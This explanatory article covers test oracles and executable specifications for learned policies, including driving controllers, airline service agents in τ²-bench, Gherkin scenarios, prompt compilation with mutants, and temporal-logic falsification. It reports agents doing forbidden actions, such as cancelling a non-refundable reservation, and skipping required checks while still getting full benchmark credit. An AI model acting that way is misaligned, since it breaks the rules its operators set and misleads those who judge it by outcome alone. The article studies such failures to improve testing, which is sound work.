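# Executable behavioural specifications and test oracles for learned policies

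## What are an executable specification and a test oracle?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as it should. A test oracle is the means of telling right behaviour from wrong. An oracle for a function that squares a number is easy to write, because it only has to multiply the input by itself and compare the result with the function's output. Oracles for most larger programs are much harder to write, and researchers have built up a literature on them since the computer scientist William Howden first used the term in 1978.

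A learned policy is a trained system, usually a neural network, that observes its surroundings and chooses what to do next, such as one that steers a car or one that chats with an airline's customers and changes their bookings. No programmer wrote the rule that connects its observations to its actions, so a tester has to state separately what it should do. If a program can check that statement against a recorded run, as with "the gap to the car ahead never falls below ten metres", the statement is an executable specification. It also gives the tester a test oracle, which is any means of judging whether a run is acceptable. A person who watches the run and judges it is also an oracle, even without a written specification.

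Papers on customer-service agents use "policy" for the company's written rules. Here we call those rules the rulebook, and "policy" always means the learned rule.

### A car and an airline desk

For example, a controller might drive one car behind another. Ten times a second, it receives the gap between the cars and their speeds, and it returns an acceleration or a braking force. When the car ahead slows down, the controller must slow its own car early enough to keep a safe gap, such as the ten metres mentioned above.

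In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), a customer asked a language model acting as an airline service agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's terms did not allow the cancellation, so the agent should have refused, but it cancelled the reservation at the end of a smooth and polite conversation.

That conversation took place in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service from the company Sierra. Its airline part has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *τ²-Bench*). The agent works on the database through twelve tools, which are functions it can call by name. Six only read the database, and the other six, including `cancel_reservation`, write to it. A second language model plays the customer from a short script. In one script, Sophia Silva wants the same flight she took on May 10, in economy,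 with an extra passenger. She will pay up to $500, using only one travel certificate, and will drop the extra passenger if the price is higher. The scripts are this detailed so that each task has one solvable path, which lets the benchmark treat one final database as the right answer.

The agent's prompt contains the rulebook. Before cancelling, the agent must obtain the customer's user ID, the reservation number and the reason. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent has to hand the case to a human. Otherwise it may cancel if at least one of four conditions holds:

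- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline itself cancelled the flight;
- the reservation is in business class;
- the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason given.

The booking system checks none of this, so a call to `cancel_reservation` succeeds even when the cancellation is forbidden. The task therefore tests whether the agent itself follows the rules.

τ²-bench has five kinds of scoring criterion, and each task uses some subset of them: a comparison of databases, assertions about the final state, assertions in plain English about the conversation, a check that the agent told the customer certain facts, and a check that certain actions occurred. Airline scores rest on the final database and the required facts, according to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a paper on enforcing rulebooks by formal means. So the main oracle is a final-state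 oracle, one that compares the end state with a reference. In the running example it gets the answer right. The database shows a cancellation that the reference lacks, and the run fails.

### From a run to a verdict

Write $\pi$ for the policy, $s_0$ for the start state and $z$ for the random seed, the number that fixes every chance event in the run. At each step $t$ the policy receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, the world changes, and the next observation follows. The record of all this is the trajectory:

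$$h = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_T, a_T, o_{T+1}) = \mathrm{Run}(\pi, s_0, z)$$

An oracle is a function $D$ with $D(h) \in \{\text{pass}, \text{fail}\}$. A test case consists of a start state and an oracle, plus a seed if the tester controls it.

The airline agent's start state includes the database, the rulebook, the customer's script and a clock, which the rulebook sets to 15:00 on 15 May 2024. Without a fixed clock, the 24-hour rule would permit a request on one day and forbid the same request on the next. The car's start state includes positions, speeds and perhaps the grip of the road. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of the field, Barr, Harman and colleagues count resetting a system to its start state as a stimulus, just like giving it an input.

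The seed enters because a language model normally draws each word at random from a set of probabilities. The simulated customer does the same, and a driving simulator may add noise to its sensors. With $z$ fixed, the verdict is the same every time. Testers often cannot fix it, for instance when the model sits behind another company's interface, and then a single verdict is one draw from a distribution. What the policy has in that case is a pass probability,

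$$p(s_0) = \Pr_z\big[D(\mathrm{Run}(\pi, s_0, z)) = \text{pass}\big],$$

which takes repeated runs to estimate. Barres and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which should make them pick the likeliest word each time, and still saw tasks that an agent solved in some of its four runs and not in others.

The survey by Barr and colleagues formally defines an oracle as a partial function, which means it may return no verdict for some runs. This is sensible because some runs are evidence of very little, such as one in which the simulated customer drops out before asking for anything. Im points out that a benchmark's scorer, by contrast, always returns a verdict, valid or not. The survey also defines a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of pass or fail. Uncertainty in the oracle is separate from chance in the run, but a test can easily have both, as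 when a language model judges another model's conversation.

### The oracle problem

The test oracle problem, as Barr and colleagues call it, is how to tell correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. They treat it as the bottleneck in automated testing, because tools that generate thousands of inputs are of little use if a person has to inspect every output. They quote an older remark about "non-testable" programs, which people write to find an answer they don't have, so there is nothing to compare the output with. The remark fits learned policies well, since a tester who had a formula for the right braking force at every moment could use that formula instead of training a policy.

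The survey defines an oracle's mistakes relative to the ground truth $G$, a perfect oracle that always gives the right answer and that nobody has outside trivial cases. A false alarm is a correct run that the oracle fails, and a miss is a faulty run that it passes. An oracle $D$ is sound if it has no misses (it passes a run only if $G$ does) and complete if it has no false alarms (it passes every run that $G$ passes). In general no usable oracle is both, so in practice testers have to choose which error to tolerate.

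The survey sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the source of the oracle's verdict. The largest group, with 317 publications, concerns specified oracles, which judge behaviour against a formal statement of what is required. The ten-metre rule for the car is an example. The work lies in turning prose into something a program can evaluate, which can be hard even when the rule is plain. The airline rulebook requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any action that updates the booking database. It lists these actions in parentheses as booking, modifying flights, editing baggage, changing cabin and updating passenger details. The list omits cancelling, although cancelling plainly updates the database. Whoever writes a checker has to decide whether cancelling also requires a "yes", a question a human reader would easily overlook.

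Derived oracles (245 publications) take the verdict from another artefact, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. A tester of the car controller could replay last year's recorded traffic situations and flag any where the new controller brakes much later than the old one did. This takes little effort but assumes that the old controller was right.

An implicit oracle (76 publications) detects failures that would be wrong in almost any program. The standard example is a crash. For the airline agent, it might flag a call to a tool that does not exist, or the same call repeated until the budget runs out. It cannot detect the forbidden cancellation, because that call is well-formed.

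The remaining 56 publications address cases with no automatic oracle, where a human has to read the record and decide. Im recorded 2,160 conversations and had two annotators label 120 of them, which gives a fair idea of how much work labelling takes. The makers of τ²-bench did the human work in advance by specifying the correct final state for each task, so a program can do the comparison. An airline with live customers has no such reference for its next call.

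### What changes when the program is learned

In ordinary booking software, a tester can open the source code, find the line that compares the time since booking with 24 hours, and see if someone typed 42 instead. A neural network has no such line. The closest equivalent for the airline agent is the rulebook in its prompt, which the model may not follow.

Testers also use source code to judge their own tests. They make mutants, which are copies of the system with a deliberate fault, and check whether the tests detect the fault. They also measure coverage, the share of some list of items, classically the lines or branches of the code, that the tests exercise. When there is no code, both methods need something else to alter or count. A mutant of the airline agent might be a copy whose rulebook lacks the insurance condition, and the list for coverage might be the four grounds for cancelling,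 so that tests which exercise three of them cover 75%. These substitutes are improvised, and Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, find no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough; practitioners rely on project-specific judgement.

Many different actions can also be acceptable. The car may brake early and gently or a little later and harder, and the airline agent may ask for the reservation number or look it up. An oracle that compared each run with one recorded good run would raise frequent false alarms. Huo and colleagues describe correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", and an assertion has to allow legitimate variation while still catching real faults. If the random seed varies, the same test can also pass on one run and fail on the next with nothing else changed.

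Finally, errors build up. A policy's actions affect what it observes next, so a car that brakes slightly late has a smaller gap and a harder decision at the next step. Huo and colleagues describe the same pattern in language-model agents, where misreading the instructions at the start may not surface as an error until the end of the run. Agents that fix software issues often take more than 40 steps. If each of 40 steps had an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance of an error-free run would be $0.99^{40}$, or about 67%. Real steps are not independent, and some errors are recoverable, so this figure only roughly illustrates why long runs are fragile.

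### The right end state by the wrong route

A final-state oracle checks only the last state, so two trajectories that end in the same state always get the same verdict. Suppose a customer asks the airline agent to add a checked bag. One agent states the bag and the $50 charge, waits for the customer to say "yes", and then adds it. Another adds it immediately, which the rulebook forbids. The resulting databases are identical, so the scores are too. Similarly, a car controller that let the gap shrink to one metre and then fell back to forty metres would look faultless to anyone who measured only the final gap. The design of τ²-bench doesn't require this limitation, since Barres and colleagues define the reward on a state that includes the full conversation log, but the airline scores make little use of that log.

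*Soteria* (2026), a paper on holding agents to formally verified plans, describes a recorded case in which a customer wanted two reservations cancelled. The agent looked them up, upgraded one to business class, cancelled both, and got full credit. *Soteria* counts two violations. The first is that the agent never checked whether the customer had already flown part of the trip. This complaint is fair, because skipping the check would not change the database if no part had been flown. The second, that the upgrade was an illicit way around the cancellation rules, is weaker. The rulebook allows a change of cabin on any unflown reservation and allows cancellation in business class, and it does not forbid doing one after the other. The database also records the cabin, so a match suggests that the benchmark's reference solution contains the upgrade.

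How often this happens depends heavily on which rules one counts. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, looked for airline tasks in which the agent skipped a required check but still ended in the right state. Im gives their result as 8 to 17% of state-changing calls. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, report a much higher rate: of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. But they counted every explicit rule that a language model could extract from the prompt. By far the most common breach in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the rulebook forbids but which would probably matter little to customers. At the other extreme, the audit in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* covered 1,368 runs in the benchmark's retail shop, where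 an agent may not alter an order again once it has changed the items. Three runs changed the delivery address in a later turn, and all three got full marks because changing the address first, which is allowed, leads to the same database.

The remedy is an oracle that examines the trajectory. A trace check applies fixed rules to the order and content of the agent's actions. Im uses nearly the simplest possible check, which tests whether the task required a change to the database and whether a change occurred. If the agent made a change when the task required none, the check labels the run a "premature commitment". This catches the forbidden cancellation without comparing databases. The check would still pass the agent that added the bag without asking, because that task did require a change. To catch that agent, the check would also need a rule that the user must say "yes" before the change.

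## Can the behaviour of an AI agent or robot be specified as Given–When–Then examples?

The people at an airline who know its cancellation rules best usually don't write code, so they can't write a trace check themselves. Behaviour-driven development is one answer to the same problem in ordinary software projects. It grew out of test-driven development, in which programmers write a test before the code that should pass it. In behaviour-driven development, programmers and business staff agree on short, concrete examples of what the software should do. Each example has three parts: *Given* a starting situation, *When* something happens, *Then* a certain outcome follows.

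Teams write these examples, or scenarios, in Gherkin, a small set of grammar rules for plain text. A tool such as Cucumber runs them against the software and reports which ones passed. *An Agent-Based Approach for Automating Behavior-Driven Development* (Belo de Alcântara Júnior, Costa and Montandon, 2026) gives the example of a cash machine that must not let customers overdraw. Alice has 234.56 in her account, asks for 200 and should get it. Hamza has 198.76, asks for the same amount and should be declined. A bank manager can read both scenarios and correct them. Short functions, called step code, connect each line to the banking software. One function creates the account, another attempts the withdrawal, and others compare the result with the expected one.

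### The airline refusal in Gherkin

A scenario for the forbidden cancellation could look like this:

```gherkin
Scenario: Economy ticket, no insurance, change of plan
  Given the time is 2024-05-15 15:00
  And Ana has economy reservation R1, booked 2024-05-10, uninsured
  When Ana asks to cancel R1 because of a change of plan
  Then the agent does not cancel R1
  And the agent refuses the request
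```

It has five steps, the most that Cucumber's *Gherkin Reference* recommends. In Python, with an invented helper class `Airline` for the simulated booking system, the step code could be:

```python
@given("the time is {time}")
def set_clock(test, time):
    test.airline = Airline(clock=time)

@given("{name} has economy reservation {res}, booked {date}, uninsured")
def add_booking(test, name, res, date):
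    test.airline.add(res, owner=name, cabin="economy", booked=date,
                     insurance=False, flight_status="scheduled")

@when("{name} asks to cancel {res} because of {reason}")
def ask(test, name, res, reason):
    test.run = test.airline.chat(name, f"Please cancel {res}. Reason: {reason}.")

@then("the agent does not cancel {res}")
def no_cancellation(test, res):
    assert not test.run.called("cancel_reservation", reservation_id=res)

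@then("the agent refuses the request")
def refusal(test):
    assert test.run.decision == "refuse"
```

The words in braces are slots, so the same functions work for other customers and reservations. The *Given* functions set the clock and put the booking in the database. The *When* function passes Ana's request to the agent and records the trajectory. Only the *Then* functions form the oracle. They use `assert`, which fails the test if the condition after it is false. The check for "does not cancel" is a trace check that searches the run for a call to `cancel_reservation` with Ana's reservation number.

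The check for "refuses the request" is harder to write, because an agent can refuse in many ways and a search for the word "cannot" would raise false alarms. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, avoids the problem by making the agent end every turn by calling a tool named `respond`, which has a fixed field for the decision. The code above assumes such a field, but it would still miss an agent that enters "refuse" there and tells Ana that her flight is cancelled.

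Cucumber describes a Gherkin file as an "unambiguous executable specification", but much of its precision is in the step code. The scenario above doesn't mention whether Ana has already flown part of the trip or whether the airline has cancelled her flight, and either fact would change the right answer. The step code rules out both by setting the flight status to "scheduled", but a manager who reads only the scenario won't see this setting.

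Step code also takes most of the work. Belo de Alcântara Júnior and colleagues built BrinAI, a group of language-model agents that reads a project's code, writes the missing step code, runs it and repairs it. BrinAI got 77 of 171 scenarios from open-source projects to run, compared with 22 for the best model that wrote the code in one attempt. It cost about ten cents per scenario, compared with half a cent for the single attempt. A scenario that runs may still check nothing, because a step with an empty function runs without error.

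### Scripting the model's replies

Ana's scenario calls the real model, so each run takes time, costs money and may end differently. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), a paper from BMW and Amazon Web Services, replaces the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns replies the tester wrote in advance. In one test of an agent that helps drivers, the mock greets the driver, asks permission to scan the car and calls the diagnosis tools. This scripted opening brings every run to the same point in the conversation. Then the real model takes over, and the driver asks for winter tyres next Monday. The test passes if the trajectory contains a search for free appointments and a booking with the right reason.

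If the tester scripts all the model's replies, the test covers only the software around the model. Such a test can still be useful. For example, a tester of the airline agent could script the forbidden call to `cancel_reservation` and check whether anything stops it, which nothing in τ²-bench would. But it can't measure how often the real model would make that call. The 96% code coverage that Kohl and colleagues report for the driver agent has the same limit, because it counts 136 statements of ordinary code and none of the model's behaviour. Their evidence for the method is qualitative and comes from their own developers' experience. Most agent projects seem to test mainly the ordinary code around the model. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that conventional regression tests dominate, while tests of whether an agent oversteps its limits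 are much less systematic.

### Pick-and-place tests for a robot arm

Robot competitions publish acceptance criteria in prose, and human judges decide whether a robot has met them. Nguyen, Wrede and Hochgeschwender (2025), in *Automated Behaviour-Driven Acceptance Testing of Robotic Systems*, turned such criteria into Gherkin tests that run in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator. In one scenario, a cube is at a table, and a robot arm picks it up and places it in a bin. Afterwards, the cube must be at the bin, and the arm must not have collided with the bin on the way.

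"Is located at" becomes a geometric test. The step code takes the cube's position $(x, y, z)$ from the simulator and checks that it lies within the bounds of the bin:

$$x_{\min} \le x \le x_{\max}, \quad y_{\min} \le y \le y_{\max}, \quad z_{\min} \le z \le z_{\max}.$$

To check "does not collide", the code adds up how far the bin moves during the run and reports a collision if the total exceeds 5 cm. An arm that knocks the bin 3 cm sideways passes, although most people who read the scenario would call that a collision. The threshold may well be sensible, but again it appears only in the code.

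Standard Gherkin also can't express when a condition must hold. The arm must hold the cube between picking it up and putting it down, and it must avoid the bin throughout. Nguyen and colleagues therefore designed their own language with phrases such as "from pick start until place end", and generated ordinary Gherkin files from it. The car controller's specification must also express timing, because the ten-metre gap must hold at every moment of the drive.

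The tests covered 14 scenarios, one for each pairing of seven objects with two bins. Nguyen and colleagues ran each scenario ten times in every combination of two arms, two spreads of starting positions and three bin heights. The Panda arm passed 427 of its 840 runs and the UR10 arm passed 329 of its 840. The line that failed often helped identify the cause. Most UR10 failures were collisions. The control routine carries every object at a fixed height of 30 cm, which can be too low when a large object hangs from the UR10's suction cup over a tall bin. The Panda's gripper tended to slip instead, especially when the objects were close together. The routine came with the simulator and was not learned, but the checks use only the recorded motion, so they would also work for a learned policy.

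Nguyen and colleagues still had to write all the step code by hand, including the timing of each measurement. They also relied on the simulator to report the exact position of every object. A real robot would need a camera and recognition software to detect whether the cube is in the bin, and that software can be wrong.

### From a specification file to a tested prompt

Rehan's method uses examples to build the agent as well as to test it. A person writes a specification, and language models turn it into tests and then revise the agent's prompt until the agent passes them. Rehan calls this "compiling" the prompt. The process changes the agent's instructions and the descriptions of its tools but leaves the underlying model the same.

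The specification is a YAML file, a plain-text format for structured data. It contains the agent's tools, its rules in order of priority, and a decision tree with the required action at the end of each branch. It also lists faults that the tests should be able to detect. From this file a language model writes the tests, and it may include an expectation only if it can cite the clause that requires it. For the airline agent, the three types of test would look like this:

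- A *minimum functionality test* checks one branch of the tree with a simple case, such as Ana's request and the refusal.
- An *invariance test* rewords the request ("Something else came up, so please scrap R1") and expects the same decision.
- A *directional test* changes one condition and expects the decision to change. If Ana has insurance, the agent must still refuse when her plans change, but it may cancel when she is ill, because the insurance in τ²-bench covers health and weather.

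These types come from CheckList, which *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced as a method for testing language-processing models. The minimum functionality test is modelled on the unit test, which programmers use for small pieces of code. The other two types come from metamorphic testing, which compares outputs before and after a known change to the input. They were attractive because they worked on unlabelled text. Rehan applies the same types to tool calls and takes the expected actions from the specification.

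The tests use scripted conversations and fixed tool results. Some results contain planted values, such as a fake social security number, and the test fails if one appears in the agent's reply. A second instance of the model runs 40 to 70% of the tests, groups the failures by cause, and makes the smallest edit to the prompt that should fix the largest group. It repeats this for up to six rounds. The remaining tests stay hidden from it and show whether the prompt also works on cases it was not tuned to.

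Finally, a third instance makes mutants of the finished prompt, for example one that lets the agent skip the identity check. A separate probe confirms that the fault really changes the agent's behaviour, and Rehan discards a mutant if this fails five times. About 87% of the planned faults took effect. The visible tests then run on each remaining mutant:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants that fail at least one visible test}}{\text{mutants whose fault took effect}}$$

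Rehan tried the method on four specifications, each with a first version and a revised version that had new or stricter rules. Each version had three trials, for a total of 24. A trial counts as compiled if the prompt passed all its visible tests.

| Agent | First version compiled | Revised version compiled | Hidden tests passed, first | Hidden tests passed, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 97.6% | 62.5% |
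| Data analysis | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 96.6% | 88.3% |
| Incident response | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 95.2% | 80.3% |
| Expense approval | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 99.2% | 81.8% |
| All | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 97.3% | 77.7% |

The first versions did very well. The revised versions are more worrying because they passed every visible test and still failed more than a fifth of the hidden ones. They mostly kept their old behaviour, passing 97% of a separate set of tests for things the revision should have left alone, so the failures were mainly on the new version's own tests. Some of the hidden tests may also have been wrong, since the same model wrote them.

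The average mutation score was 96% for the first versions and 100% for the revised ones. Two mutants survived in the first versions. The tests missed one, a data analyst that made up numbers, in one of three runs. They missed the other, an incident assistant that skipped the lookup in its runbook (the written procedure for handling an incident), in both successful runs. Rehan reports that the revised versions closed both gaps, but the evidence is weak for the invented numbers. If a test suite misses that mutant a third of the time, two suites will both catch it with probability $(2/3)^2$, or 44%, even without any improvement.

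All these averages exclude the six trials that did not compile, so they describe the method when it works. The study also used a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write the tests, edit the prompts, make the mutants and act as the agent. If the model misread a clause, it could easily repeat the mistake in the visible tests, the hidden tests and the agent's answers, and no test would fail. Rehan did not try the method without the hidden tests or the mutants, or compare it with other prompt optimisers. The results therefore show that the whole procedure can work on four small specifications, with 10 to 14 decision points each, but not which parts of it matter.

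### How good are the scenarios that models write?

Rehan's specifications were written for the purpose. In *From Law to Gherkin*, Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) used rougher material: 30 provisions from food-safety regulations. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, both current in early 2025, turn each provision into Gherkin. Ten software students rated the 60 resulting specifications, with two students rating each one. Of the 120 ratings, 108 were "fully clear" and 90 were "fully complete". The two models did about equally well.

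The students' comments are more informative than their ratings, and 64 of the comments described a possible problem. One provision requires inspectors to determine the quantity of a packaged liquid on the assumption that it is at 20 °C. The model wrote a scenario in which the system shows a warning and blocks the measurement at any other temperature. The provision includes no warning, and an inspector can measure the liquid as it is and convert the volume. Another provision requires the words "Imported by" or "Imported for", in English and French, before the name of the Canadian company on certain labels. The model's scenario required the name but not those words.

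Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most dangerous fault, and they seem right. A reviewer reading the scenarios can see an invented warning but not a missing clause, and the software can then pass every test while breaking the law. The completeness ratings are probably too generous for the same reason. The students were not lawyers and had no reference answer, so they may have missed some of the clauses that the models omitted. Newer models may well omit less, but a reviewer would still have to compare the scenarios with the law clause by clause.

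Models also tend to leave out scenarios in which something goes wrong. The prompt in *Epic-Organized vs. Requirement-Aligned Gherkin* (2026) therefore requires at least one negative or unusual case for every feature. Such cases matter a lot for the airline agent, because an agent that cancelled everything would pass if all the scenarios were about permitted cancellations.

### Vague rules and the cases between examples

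Some rules are too vague for a *Then* line. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), a study of ambiguity in rulebooks, quotes the airline's rule on delayed flights, under which the agent "can offer a certificate as a gesture". The rulebook sets the amount at $50 per passenger but leaves open whether an agent that offers nothing has failed. Rehan's file format has a section for examples that settle such questions. Without such examples, the test writer may produce one test that expects an agent to ask what "top customers" means and another that expects it to answer straight away.

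No prompt can satisfy two tests that contradict each other. In several failed trials, getting one test to pass made another fail, and vice versa. Rehan suggests that more rounds or clarification from a person would help, but if the tests are contradictory, only clarification can. The airline rulebook could easily cause such a clash, because it forbids modifying basic economy flights but lets basic economy passengers change cabin. A test writer who counts a cabin change as a modification will expect a refusal where the rulebook allows the change. In a way this is a strength of examples, because they expose the clash before a customer runs into it.

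Other qualities don't fit the format at all. Rehan gives "be empathetic" as an example of an instruction that is hard to test precisely. A scenario can require the agent to apologise for a delay, but a check for the expected words would pass a cold apology and fail a warm reply that didn't use them. Hassani and colleagues expect similar trouble with laws that state broad principles or leave room for discretion, but the provisions they used were mostly concrete and measurable.

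Even clear, correct examples leave out the cases between them. Suppose nobody has flown any part of the trip. The airline's four grounds for cancelling then depend on five yes-or-no facts, because the insurance ground requires both that the customer has insurance and that it covers the reason. These facts have 32 combinations, and the agent must refuse in only three. Ana's scenario covers one of the three. The other two are an insured customer whose plans have changed and an uninsured customer who is ill, and an agent would probably refuse less reliably in both. Even all 32 scenarios would leave out a customer who booked exactly 24 hours ago, or one who keeps arguing after the first refusal.

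In *PICKLES*, Rodríguez and van den Bos (2026) measured such gaps in a traffic-management system that reports faulty road sensors. They combined four scenarios into one model of the system, with 26 transitions between states. The scenarios covered eight of those transitions when run separately, because each began from the initial state and none tested what happens when one event follows another. Similarly, an airline test suite with one scenario for upgrades and another for cancellations would never test an upgrade followed by a cancellation.

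Rodríguez and van den Bos propose replacing fixed values with variables that have stated ranges, so that a program can generate the tests. With a coarse grid of sensor positions, the scenarios allow 298 sets of faulty sensors, and they estimate that one fixed example per scenario would cover about 1.5% of the possible inputs. Their calculation also shows how easy it is to make a mistake at a boundary. They count sensors at positions 1.5 and 2.0 as inside a critical section that runs from 1.5 to 2.0, but their scenario requires positions strictly between the two. By that wording, all 298 sets belong to the scenario with no faulty sensor in the critical section. A rule with ranges is close to a property, which is a condition that must hold for every input in a stated range, but someone still has to decide what happens at the endpoints.

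## How can a requirement on a neural controller be turned into an automatic search for failures?

The car's ten-metre rule has to hold throughout the drive, and standard Gherkin has no way to express "throughout". Signal temporal logic does. It is a notation for requirements on signals, which are measured quantities that change over time, such as speed or the gap to the car ahead. A formula starts from comparisons such as "gap ≥ 10" and combines them with "and", "or", "not" and three operators for time:

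- "always", $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$: the condition $\varphi$ holds at every moment from $a$ to $b$ seconds from now;
- "eventually", $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at some moment in that window;
- "until", $\varphi\,U_{[a,b]}\,\psi$: $\psi$ becomes true at some moment in the window, and $\varphi$ holds up to then.

The ten-metre rule for a 60-second drive is $G_{[0,60]}(\text{gap} \ge 10)$. Operators can also sit inside one another. Suppose that whenever the gap is under 20 m, the speed must fall below 10 m/s within 2 seconds:

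$$G\big(\text{gap} < 20 \ \rightarrow\ F_{[0,2]}(\text{speed} < 10)\big)$$

Under the formula, a car that stays within 20 m may speed up again as long as it drops below 10 m/s at least once in every two seconds, a point the prose leaves open. To require the car to stay below 10 m/s for five seconds, a tester would have to replace the right-hand side with $F_{[0,2]}\,G_{[0,5]}(\text{speed} < 10)$.

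### From a formula to a number

A program can check such a formula against a recorded run and return true or false. It can also return a robustness value $\rho$, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the number is the margin. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, list the standard rules:

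| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| speed < 10 | 10 − speed |
| not $\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi)$ |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | the smaller of $\rho(\varphi)$ and $\rho(\psi)$ |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | the larger of $\rho(\varphi)$ and $\rho(\psi)$ |
| always $\varphi$ | the smallest $\rho(\varphi)$ in the window |
| eventually $\varphi$ | the largest $\rho(\varphi)$ in the window |

"And" takes the smaller of its two parts' values because both parts must hold. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so it takes the larger of $-\rho(A)$ and $\rho(B)$. For the ten-metre rule, the result is the smallest gap during the drive, minus 10.

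The braking rule takes a little more work. Here is a run with one sample per second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 30 | 22 | 18 | 16 | 17 |
| Speed (m/s) | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 9 |

The check covers start times of 0, 1 and 2 s because a start at 3 s would need the speed at 5 s, which is after the recording ends.

| Start time | Gap − 20 | Largest 10 − speed in the next 2 s | Larger of the two |
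|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | +10 | −3 | +10 |
| 1 s | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| 2 s | −2 | +1 | +1 |

"Always" takes the smallest entry in the last column, so the robustness value is +1. The car meets the rule with 1 m/s to spare. If the last speed is 11 m/s instead of 9, the bottom entry in that column becomes the larger of −2 and −1, so the robustness value is −1.

The last column mixes metres with metres per second. This never changes the verdict, because changing units can't change a margin's sign, but it can change which signal sets the overall value. With speeds in km/h, the limit is 36 and the last speed is 32.4, so the bottom row becomes +3.6 and the smallest entry is now the +2 from the gap at 1 s. A search that tries to lower the value would then look for traffic that closes the gap at 1 s instead of traffic that keeps the car fast at 4 s. Dividing each margin by a typical size for that signal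 helps, but someone has to choose the typical sizes, and that choice also affects what the search looks for.

### Searching for the lowest value

Falsification is a search for an input that makes the system violate its specification. With a robustness value, it becomes a minimisation problem:

$$\min_{x_0,\,u}\ \rho\big(\varphi,\ \mathrm{Sim}(x_0, u)\big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the start state, $u$ is the input over time, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ runs the system and records the signals. For the car, $u$ could be the speed of the car ahead. The controller stays the same while the search varies only the traffic around it. Any run with a negative value is a counterexample, and the search can stop once it finds one.

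Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through a standard example, a simulated vehicle with an automatic gearbox. Its speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each input the search tries is a list of ten numbers, made up of seven throttle settings and three brake settings spread evenly over 50 seconds, and the simulator fills in the values between them. Full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds, and a robustness value of about +0.4. Full throttle at all seven gives a top speed of 120.2, which violates the requirement by 0.2.

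The true-or-false verdict would be "pass" for both the near miss and a car that stayed parked. Their robustness values differ, so the search can use them to move toward failures.

The value often guides the search poorly, though. Under the min and max rules, one signal at one moment usually sets the whole value. In the braking example that is the speed at 4 s, so changing the speed at 3 s from 12 to 11 m/s leaves the value at +1. The surface has a kink where a different moment starts to set the value, and it can have many separate dips. Signals with only a few possible values, such as the selected gear, make the search harder still. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that the value stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 over whole regions, where a search has no slope to follow. Most tools therefore use methods that need only the value at each point, not derivatives.

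Simulations can also be slow, so several tools learn a faster approximation of the system, called a surrogate, and search that instead. A counterexample found on the surrogate may be spurious, so the tool has to re-run it on the real system. If the real system passes, Kötz and colleagues add the new run to the training data and refit the surrogate. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead add constraints that exclude the spurious counterexample from the next search.

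### What the ARCH-COMP results show

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify or falsify such systems. In its falsification category, each tool gets ten runs per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per run. Organisers compare the number of successful runs and the average number of simulations in them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested a language model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, as the searcher on 21 requirements from the 2025 edition. Its prompt contained the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the last ten attempts. Each attempt included its output signals, its robustness value and the moment that determined that value. The model then proposed one new input, the simulator ran it, and the loop repeated up to 100 times.

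The language model ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties. On six requirements, its first simulation found a counterexample in all ten runs. Much of this success came from the meaning of the words in the prompt. In a separate test on the 120 speed limit, the smaller gpt-5-nano needed an average of 25 simulations when the prompt only numbered the inputs, but 1.4 when it included the formula and names such as "throttle" and "brake".

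Neural controllers were much harder for it. Four of the requirements concern systems with neural controllers. Three (NN, NNβ and NNx) are for a neural network controller, and one (SC) is for a steam condenser with a recurrent network. FReaK, which fits a linear surrogate to transformed measurements and solves for the least robust run, was the best competition tool on all four.

| Requirement | FReaK | Random sampling | Language model |
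|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10 of 10 runs, 2.0 simulations | 10 of 10, 38.6 | 1 of 10, 97.0 |
| NNβ | 10 of 10, 30.9 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| NNx | 10 of 10, 192.3 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 1.0 |
| SC | 10 of 10, 45.1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

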